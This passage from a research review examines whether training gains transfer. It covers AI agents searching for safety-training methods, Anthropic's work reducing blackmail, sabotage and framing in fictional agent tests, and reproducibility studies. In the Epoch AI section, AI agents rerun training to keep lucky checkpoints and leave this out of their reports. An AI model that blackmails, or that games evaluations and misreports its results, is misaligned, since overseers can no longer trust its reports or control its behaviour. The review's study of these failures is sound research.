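Methods near the middle of the ranking were almost as safe in the audit as the winners. For deception, the winner was at most about 0.7 points safer than the middle method, given the margins of error, while the middle method was 2.1 points safer than the untrained model. Search scores were therefore useful for separating poor methods from decent ones, but much less useful for choosing among the best.

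This pattern could come from overfitting to the search benchmarks or from a limit on how safe such small models can become in 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

The researchers also repeated two searches but let the agents train only methods that a language model judged to be novel. In both cases, the search scores failed to identify the method that did better in the audit. For sycophancy, the novel method closed 34% of the gap in the search, compared with 23% for the ordinary method, but it did worse in the audit. For power seeking, both methods closed 41%, but the novel one was far safer in the audit.

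### When the audit becomes the search score

In the main study, the agents fixed one failure at a time, which is a narrower task than aligning a model for general use. *PostTrainBench*, a benchmark from March 2026, reports a similar limit for training after the initial stage. Agents could improve a model for a particular purpose but could not match the broad training done by expert teams. In a later study by Zhou and colleagues, agents matched a manufacturer's fine-tuned model on a hidden test suite, which suggests that agents are starting to overcome this limit. On the tests used during development, their model scored 67.3 and the manufacturer's scored 66.5.

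Chen and colleagues also ran searches that covered ten safety problems at once. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. Scoring each method on dozens of benchmarks would have taken too long, so the agents used Petri audits as the search score. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. These are large improvements, but the audits that measured them had also guided the search.

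In the study's most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap in the audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

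The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the kind of audit that guided the search. A fair comparison with the released model requires an audit that the search did not use, preferably with a different auditor. The experiment is still informative because it used a production-quality model, a type the April study had barely tested.

### What the capability check missed

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities. They tested each trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions about the form of the answer. A method failed if the 95% interval for the trained model's score on any of these tests lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

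With 200 prompts, each interval extends about 6 points either way. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 11 to 13 points, so any smaller loss passes. For all ten failures, the chosen method lowered the score on the instruction-following test, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

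No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some of the searches started from the same model. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The researchers are more careful, saying that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss. In the later version of the paper, they also changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" and dropped "reliably" from the title.

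The researchers kept the check small because it had to run for every method the agents submitted, but they could have given the ten chosen methods a longer test. Comparing the trained and untrained models prompt by prompt would also have detected smaller losses without new data.

A search also tends to select methods that degrade the model as much as a check allows. In the week-long searches, a method was rejected if it made the model refuse more harmless requests than before, beyond the margin of error. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed scored 21.6 on the combined safety measure, and the best one that failed scored 48.0. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 failed because they made the model refuse too often. The winner on the 72-billion-parameter model passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. When agents try hundreds of methods under such a limit, the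 winner is likely to be close to it and may have passed only because of a lucky measurement.

### Training close to the evaluation

Anthropic's human researchers ran into a related problem while trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, the model works as an agent with a goal and can pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it did these things.

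| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets produced equally good results on these tests, but not on a broader automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on situations similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score, even though its training data contained only conversations with users and no situations in which the AI itself was tempted.

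Training close to an evaluation can therefore make it useless as a warning, because the score can improve while the wider problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, may have shown this effect. Anthropic trained it on situations of this kind, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

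Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training data generalizes better when it differs from the evaluation and explains why an action is right. Their experiments don't fully separate these two causes from the quality of the responses. Claude rewrote every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, misbehaviour in the tests rose from about 1% to 19%. The responses in the data that resembled the tests were not rewritten in this way. To measure how much the difference from the evaluation matters, the researchers would have to rewrite both sets in the same way and compare the trained models in the broader audit.

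The researchers also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to target the tests. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety exercises produced a smaller but significant improvement.

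The researchers also used the fictional tests to choose among many variants of the advice data, so the broader audit is again the better evidence. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with model size. They also warn that other laboratories may get different results, because the methods were developed with Anthropic's own training system, evaluations and constitution.

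## Reproduction by independent teams

The designers of a training method can test it on new tasks and larger models, but they usually reuse the code, training system and evaluations they developed it with. Another team can change those too. It can rerun the original code, reimplement the method from its published description or try it in a new setting.

### Rerunning, rewriting and changing the setting

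Rerunning the published code can show that it produces the published number, and using fresh seeds can show whether that number was lucky. But a rerun repeats every bug, untuned baseline and poor choice of tasks in the original. For example, if a new loss beats the usual one by 2 points only because a bug in the designers' code lowers the baseline's score by 2 points, a team that reruns the code will find the same gain.

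A team that writes both losses from scratch will find no gain. If a gain does reappear in the new code, the method as described probably caused it, but a gain on the original tasks is not evidence that the method works on other tasks.

Evidence that a method works beyond its original tasks has to come from a new setting, such as other datasets, models or training lengths. Independent teams often reimplement the method and change the setting at the same time, as in most comparisons of preference losses. The outside test of VeLO, a learned optimizer, mainly changed the setting, because the method consists of trained weights that nobody can recreate from a description.

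### Transformer changes in another codebase

The best-known study of this kind tested architectures rather than training methods, but the claims it tested have the same form. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and most variants matched it in parameters or compute. They kept the training settings fixed, except that a few variants used a different optimizer. They pretrained each model on web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

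Narang and colleagues concluded that most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants they tested, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Most of the changes that helped were small (such as a different activation function), added parameters or slowed training, or were first developed in the codebase used for the tests. The researchers suggest that gains often depend on implementation details.

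Only 8 of the 51 variants beat the baseline on summarization, but 28 beat it on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Deeper and shallower networks both scored higher than the baseline on SuperGLUE, which suggests that the baseline's score was low by chance.

The tests were also not fully independent, because the study's authors included Noam Shazeer, Yi Tay and William Fedus, who had helped develop several of the successful changes. Those changes may have done well because their developers knew how to implement them, or because the codebase already suited them.

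### The same test on larger language models

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other changes, most of them more recent. For each change, they trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using the same settings throughout, and averaged its accuracy over 12 benchmarks.

Three baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. After a Bonferroni correction, two gains remained significant, 0.9 points from Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to zero, and 0.7 from HybridNorm, which moves a normalization step.

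Even these two results are uncertain, because the calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. Accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate gives HybridNorm's single run an uncorrected p-value of about 0.11. Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with three seeds, and a separate test of those runs gives $p = 0.0053$, still above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down for three of them, including HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds. The seven promising changes that finished training all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though Softpick fell from first place to sixth. These results are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Two of the seven had differed from the baseline by no more than noise at 1.2 billion parameters, so the smaller experiment may have missed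 some real gains. But all seven comparisons use a single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance.

### Code details behind PPO's advantage

A method's description can also omit the part that produces the gain. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, developed as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Both are designed to limit how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. PPO does this by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher scores.

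In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards and uses special initial weights. The TRPO baselines lacked these changes. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and changes on three simulated robots. The table gives the average rewards.

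| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO with the implementation details outscores TRPO without them by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both have the details, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and trails by 224 on Humanoid. Rerunning the two original programs would have reproduced PPO's full advantage without showing where it came from.

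Tuning may partly explain TRPO's win on Humanoid, since Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO. They also tested PPO without clipping. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 13% less than full PPO, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. It was 6% behind on Hopper and slightly ahead on Humanoid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates this result when it describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from full PPO.

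The survey also cites a later list of 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games. A team that worked only from the published formula could easily miss several and conclude that PPO doesn't work.

### When the benchmark changes

Published scores for the same method can become incomparable when the benchmark changes. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks that researchers use to test whether one agent can learn many skills. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that new reward functions at some point replaced the original ones without proper documentation. In one task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one reaches at most 10. Later papers compared their scores under the new rewards with scores copied from papers that used the old ones.

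McLean and colleagues reimplemented several methods and trained them with both sets of rewards, using ten seeds. The table gives success rates in percent on a group of ten tasks. The published score for Soft Modularization was obtained with the old rewards, and the published score for MOORE, a later method, was obtained with the new ones.

| | As published | Both with old rewards | Both with new rewards |
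|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| MOORE's lead | +16.9 | −10.0 | −1.7 |

Most of MOORE's published lead came from the change in rewards, which raised Soft Modularization's score by about 13 points. The rest disappeared because MOORE scored 5.5 points lower in the new code than in its own paper, and the change in rewards doesn't explain that drop.

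The result for all 50 tasks is less clear because McLean and colleagues report two different scores for MOORE with the new rewards on what appears to be the same test. The score is 65.3 in one table, about level with Soft Modularization's 65.8, and 72.0 in another, which would put MOORE about 6 points ahead.

Meta-World's rewards changed without notice, so anyone who reran an old method's code after updating the benchmark would have unknowingly tested the method in a new setting. The new release therefore keeps both sets of rewards and lets users choose between them.

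### Research by AI agents

AI agents that search for training methods often also write the reports on their results. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of how far people can rely on such reports, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a language-model fine-tuning method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

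On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time its own contribution was only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and in one of them Fable 5 wrote that the aim was "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up entirely, while Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that contributed little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

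Rerunning the submitted code with fresh seeds would show which scores were lucky, but a reader would still need to know the field to see that a method isn't new. The test covers only one human method, SDPO, which is hard to match because it is one of the human attempts that succeeded.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task was closer to a reproduction for them. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it didn't credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when given the paper's text.

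Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a wider range of research skills. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, GPU credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

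The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgement was much weaker. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented these underpowered negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent.

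Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Agents appear able to do the programming needed to reimplement and retest published methods, which could make reproduction much less work. However, an agent's report that a method failed needs as much checking as a report that it worked.

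### What a failed reproduction can mean

Fable 5.1's negative experiments are weak evidence against SDPO, because its human authors had already made it work. If SDPO had been untested, the same experiments might have looked like a refutation. A reproduction can fail because the new code has a bug, the description omits a necessary detail, or the original claim is false.

Suppose half of all published gains are real, and a team reproduces 60% of the real ones and, by luck, 10% of the false ones. A failed reproduction then lowers the chance that a gain is real from 50% to 31%. If the team rules out most bugs and missing details, so that it would reproduce 90% of the real gains, a failure lowers the chance to 10%.

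Teams sometimes knowingly reproduce only part of a method. Zhao and colleagues built a simplified version of HyperConnections because their shared code couldn't accommodate the full method. The simplified version lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion, but these results are little evidence about the full method.

Other faults are harder to spot. In the same study, sigmoid attention had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the method, but their formula divides each attention weight by the length of the text, which was 1,024 tokens in training and validation and is much shorter for many benchmark questions. If the program used those shorter lengths on the benchmarks, the weights would have been several times larger than in training. Repeating the tests with the divisor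 fixed at 1,024 would check this explanation.

When the original code is available, a team can first rerun it to confirm the gain, then replace one part at a time until the gain disappears. It can also give the old and new programs the same weights and the same batch of data. If both implement the same method, their losses and gradients should agree up to rounding error.

A team without the original code can ask a technique's designers to check its new version. Narang and colleagues contacted the designers of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all of them confirmed that the new version was correct. This makes bugs less likely in those six versions but gives no evidence about the others.

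Poor settings are another possible cause of a failed reproduction. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. For the other variants, they argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. However, a failure at fixed settings doesn't refute a claim that the method works when tuned.

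A replicating team should also check that its own system can reproduce a well-established result. Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware and got 48.21% instead of 48.20%. This makes a general hardware fault unlikely, though they didn't repeat the three failed 3-billion-parameter runs on that hardware. Publishing the new code also lets others look for mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO.

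Some failures to reproduce a result remain unexplained because part of the original experiment is gone. PCGrad, a method for learning several tasks at once, had a published success rate of 90% on Meta-World's ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5%, similar to what another team had found. They think the original paper probably used an early version of the benchmark that is no longer available.

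## A proposed standard for transfer evidence

Much of what an outside team needs to test a training method is easy to record during the original experiment but hard to recover later, so the standard proposed here starts before the first test run. Some machine-learning researchers already follow most of its steps. The standard requires more evidence for stronger claims, so modest claims remain easy to support.

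| Claim | Least evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Better on the search tasks | The winner and an equally tuned baseline, both retrained on those tasks with fresh seeds | The winning score from the search |
| Better on new tasks of the same kind | One evaluation on enough test tasks, drawn at random from the list that supplied the search tasks | New examples from the search tasks |
| Better under a named shift, such as from images to text | One evaluation on enough test tasks from beyond the shift, taken from several independent sources | One new benchmark |
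| Better at larger scale | Tests at three or more model sizes, with a well-tuned baseline at each | One run of a larger model |
| Better in general use | All of the above for the main shifts users will meet, plus a rebuild by an outside team on tasks it chose | Any number of tests by the designers |

A team needs evidence only for the claims it makes, but evidence for one claim doesn't always support another. A method can keep its gain when the data change from images to text and still lose it on a larger model, so a team that claims both kinds of transfer has to test both.

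### The procedure

Suppose a team has found a new loss for fine-tuning language models and wants to claim that it beats DPO. It would take these steps in order:

1. Name the target distribution and the smallest gain that matters. The team might write "models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned for conversation, mathematics or code" and "1.5 points of accuracy". The 1.5 should be the gain that would justify switching from DPO, not the gain that the budget happens to be able to detect. The team should also list the settings in which it doesn't expect the loss to work.
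2. Freeze the method and its tuning rule. The rule can be a single setting for every task, or something like "try ten random settings from these ranges and keep the best on validation data". *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of programs that design networks, recommends tuning such a program on one dataset and keeping its settings fixed on the others. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, accept retuning but count the time it takes as part of the method's cost. Either rule works if the team chooses it before seeing any test task.
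3. Keep search, selection and test tasks apart. The team lists the eligible tasks, puts related datasets into one group and assigns whole groups at random. If the search is already over, the test tasks have to come from groups it never used.
4. Tune the baseline equally. DPO gets the same ten trials on each task. Someone outside the team who knows DPO well should choose the ranges for its settings.
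5. Run enough tasks and seeds. The team fixes both numbers in advance and doesn't stop early because the gain looks good.
6. Measure at three or more model sizes. A straight line always fits two sizes perfectly, so two can't show whether a decline is levelling off.
7. Report every test task and the number of candidates tried. The report includes the tasks on which DPO won and the runs that crashed. The number of candidates lets readers judge the selection bias in the search scores. The stated cost should also cover the whole search. In the accounting that Lindauer and Hutter propose, four parallel searches of 20 hours, each followed by 5 hours of validation, cost 100 hours, even though only one of them produced the winner.
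8. Have an outside team rebuild the method from its written description and test it on some tasks of its own choosing. If the gain disappears, the two teams can compare their code.

### A design with numbers

Suppose earlier experiments suggest that the true gain has a standard deviation of 2 points between tasks, and that seeds add 1.5 points of noise to each pair of runs. With two seeds per task, the variance of one task's measured gain is $2^2 + 1.5^2/2 = 5.125$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 1.5 points at the 5% level, the team needs

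$$T = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 5.125}{1.5^2} = 17.9,$$

or 18 tasks. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it. With two seeds and two methods, that makes 72 training runs before tuning.

The formula assumes the spread of the gains is known. A t-test estimates the spread from the same 18 gains, which lowers the chance of detection to about 75%. Adding two tasks brings it back to 80%.

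Tuning takes far more runs than the comparison itself. If each method gets ten tuning trials on each task, a task requires 24 runs and the whole design 432. The second seed is therefore worthwhile. With one seed per task, the team would need 22 tasks, which takes fewer runs before tuning (44) but more in total (484).

| Smallest gain to detect | Tasks | Runs before tuning | Runs including tuning |
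|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 18 | 72 | 432 |
| 1.0 points | 41 | 164 | 984 |
| 0.5 points | 161 | 644 | 3,864 |

Detecting a gain one third as large takes nine times as many tasks, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. Extra seeds help little. Even with unlimited seeds, a 0.5-point gain requires 126 tasks, and few areas of machine learning have that many independent ones. A team that cares about such a small gain could narrow its target to a family of tasks where gains vary less. If they vary by only 1 point, 67 tasks are enough.

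The assumed spread is the weakest part of the calculation. If it comes from a pilot study on five tasks, the true spread could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the number of tasks needed could be from 7 to 148. One remedy is to have a program calculate the spread after the first ten test tasks without revealing the average gain. The team then adds tasks according to a rule it wrote down at the start.

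With 18 tasks, the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either way. A measured gain of 2.0 would show that the loss beats DPO, though the true gain could be as low as 0.9. A measured gain of 0.6 would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and 1.5. A measured gain of 0.2 would rule out the 1.5-point gain the team was looking for, which is a useful negative result.

The claim about scale requires repeating the comparison on larger models. Suppose the gains are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.4 points at 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters. The gain falls by 0.8 points each time the model quadruples in size, so a straight line predicts 0.6 points at 32 billion. If each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from −0.9 to 2.1. The gain probably shrinks as models grow, but these results are too imprecise to tell whether any of it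 remains at 32 billion parameters, so the team should limit its claim to models of up to 8 billion.

### Preregistration

Several existing practices cover parts of this procedure. One is preregistration, which means filing a time-stamped plan before a study. It is common in psychology and medicine but still unusual in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part form for it. Researchers fill in the first part before training, recording the question, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. They fill in the second part before testing, recording the finished model, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to the original plan.

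The plan should state the measure of success, because choosing it later can change the conclusion. In an earlier study, Hofman and others tried to predict how widely posts would spread on social media. They could predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts with close to 100% accuracy, largely because few posts do. When they predicted the number of reposts instead, they explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both measures could publish only the more impressive figure.

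Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students, who used survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Afterwards, the students were asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three described steps that would use the test data again, even though the form they had just filled in was meant to prevent this. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a written plan is weaker protection than a test set the researchers can't access.

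The form also covers only one prediction problem at a time. In its worked example, the test data are a random 20% of the observations. Hofman and colleagues point out that such a split measures performance only on the same distribution as the training data. To suit a training method, the form would need fields for the target distribution, the test tasks and the smallest gain that matters.

### Reporting checklists

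*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is the checklist that deals most directly with generalization, but it was designed for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or elections. It has 32 items. Authors have to name the population their claim covers, explain why their data represent it, give evidence that the result holds elsewhere, and list contexts in which they don't expect it to hold.

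Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish claims about a trained model from claims about the algorithm that trained it, but REFORMS leaves out research on machine-learning methods. They say an earlier checklist for the NeurIPS conference didn't cover the distribution behind a claim because methods researchers often aim for better benchmark scores.

For 2026, NeurIPS rejects papers that lack its checklist. Authors must state whether their claims reflect how far the results should generalize, explain which sources of variation their error bars capture, and disclose whether the project used extra compute on experiments left out of the paper. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that error bars would take too much compute. The checklist has no item on held-out tasks.

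| Rule | Target distribution | Unseen tasks | Baseline | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form by Hofman and colleagues | Research question | No | Names of baselines | No |
| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | Yes | Evidence from other contexts | Reasons for the choice | How authors selected the model |
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Scope of the claims | No | How authors chose settings | Compute for unreported experiments |
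| Practices of Lindauer and Hutter | No | No | Same protocol, plus random search | Total compute |

None of the four requires tests at several model sizes or a rebuild by another team.

A paper can meet a strict checklist and still provide little evidence about new tasks. *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Transfer Learning for Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (Deshwal, Cakmak and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to use earlier tuning experiments to speed up a new one. The paper includes the researchers' answers to a checklist from the automated machine learning community. They could truthfully answer "yes" on equal protocols, repeated runs, uncertainty and ablations (tests that vary one component), and they repeated every experiment 100 times. But the experiments cover only three target problems, so the narrow error bars apply only to those three. The researchers claim only that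 their methods do well on several benchmark problems, which their evidence supports, but the checklist would have allowed a much broader claim.

Some conferences also ask authors how much they tried. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* and the 2026 guidelines of IJCAI, another general AI conference, cover the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language technology conference, went further and covered the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search. These counts leave out discarded methods, so a team that tested 40 loss functions before choosing one could truthfully report only that it had tried six learning rates.

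Adding a checklist item on candidate methods would probably have some effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of NeurIPS in which about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data, compared with over 75% after the conference introduced its first checklist. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, and reviewers can check for code much more easily than they can count abandoned ideas. An automatic log from the training system would be harder to misreport than a number recalled at submission.

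### The cost of large tests

Large-scale tests cost too much for most university groups, which is the most practical objection to the standard. If training data grows in proportion to model size, training a model four times as large takes 16 times the compute. Running the 18-task design at three sizes, each four times the last, then takes 273 times as much compute as running it at the smallest size alone, and the largest size accounts for 94% of the total.

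Running only four of the 18 tasks at the largest size would cut the total by 73%. Four tasks are too few to establish a 1.5-point gain, but they could show that the method fails at that size. A team that can't run even these four should claim less. The exception NeurIPS makes for error bars that take too much compute is fair to small groups, provided they limit their claims to what their evidence supports.

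Whoever plans to use the method often has more reason to pay for the large test than its inventor does. Suppose a company is about to spend \$50 million on a training run, and a new optimizer has a 50% chance of cutting the cost by 10% and a 50% chance of raising it by 5%. Adopting the optimizer untested saves \$1.25 million on average. With a perfect test, the company would adopt the optimizer only if it lowered the cost, which saves \$2.5 million on average. The test is therefore worth up to \$1.25 million for this run, and more if the company will train other models.

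Shared results can also reduce the number of runs each team needs. Lindauer and Hutter recommend tables of stored results such as NAS-Bench-101. Such a table could hold the tuned baseline's result on every task, which would halve the 432 runs for each later team that used the same code and hardware. Each team would still have to run its own new optimizer, because the table can't contain results for an optimizer invented after it was made.

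Rebuilding a method has become much cheaper because AI agents can write the code. Hugging Face organized a challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. According to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the company offered \$20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who requested it, or \$15,000 in all. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

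These figures are a rough guide, since no person checked most of the verdicts and many of the tests were small. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one quick rebuild is weak evidence. A test using $20 of compute can show that a loss function runs and helps a small model, but not that it still helps at 8 billion parameters.

People need time and some reward to do larger rebuilds. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes an existing reproducibility challenge an official track for 2026. The track accepts successful as well as failed reproductions, and its scope includes whether published claims generalize.

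### Unrepresentative and outdated tasks

Another objection is that no list of tasks represents real use. This is correct, and drawing tasks at random from a list doesn't solve it. But a written list lets critics name the missing tasks, and the team or someone else can then run them.

Publishing the result for every task also lets users apply their own weights. Suppose the new loss scores 3 points higher than DPO on mathematics and 1 point lower on conversation, and half of the test tasks come from each. The average gain is 1 point. For a company whose work is 80% conversation, the expected gain is $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$ points. The company should stay with DPO, but it couldn't tell that from the average alone.

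Public test tasks also become less useful once a team publishes its results, because later searchers know which tasks to expect and language models may be trained on text about them. Lindauer and Hutter observed that two datasets still dominated architecture search after more than 300 papers, and described this as "testing on our training set of two samples". Years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet, but 18 tasks give much less protection against overfitting than thousands of images.

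An organizer can keep the test tasks secret, or draw them only after the method is frozen, as the AlgoPerf competition did with its held-out variants. However, outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes, and replacing the tasks every year makes scores from different years hard to compare. The organizer could publish each set after its last use and run the same baselines on the old and new sets, so that readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the tasks.

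### Whether strict rules slow research

Requiring 18 tasks for every new idea would stop many good ones from appearing. Researchers need to try things quickly, and a surprising result on two datasets can be worth publishing because others may know how to extend it. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ideas too broad to validate in one paper, though its reviewers still expect strong support for the claims the paper makes.

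Lindauer and Hutter reply that bad practice is what slows a field down, because quick experiments reinforce what researchers already believe. They cite general research on scientific methods but don't measure the effect in machine learning. The reply is plausible for a method that many teams will adopt, since each loses time if the gain isn't real. It is weaker for an early idea that only a few specialists will read about.

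Publication rules could also discourage teams from reporting that a gain failed to transfer. The "Negative Results" category at NeurIPS requires a surprising finding and analysis that goes beyond reporting a disappointing result. A careful 18-task comparison that finds no gain might not qualify, even though it could save other teams a lot of compute. If the method was already published, the reproducibility track is a better place for the comparison.

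The proposed standard applies only to claims that a method will work beyond the datasets it was tested on. A team could test a promising loss function on three datasets and publish it, naming those datasets in the abstract and making no claim about others. The longer procedure would be necessary only if the team or someone else wanted to tell users that the loss function will also work for them.
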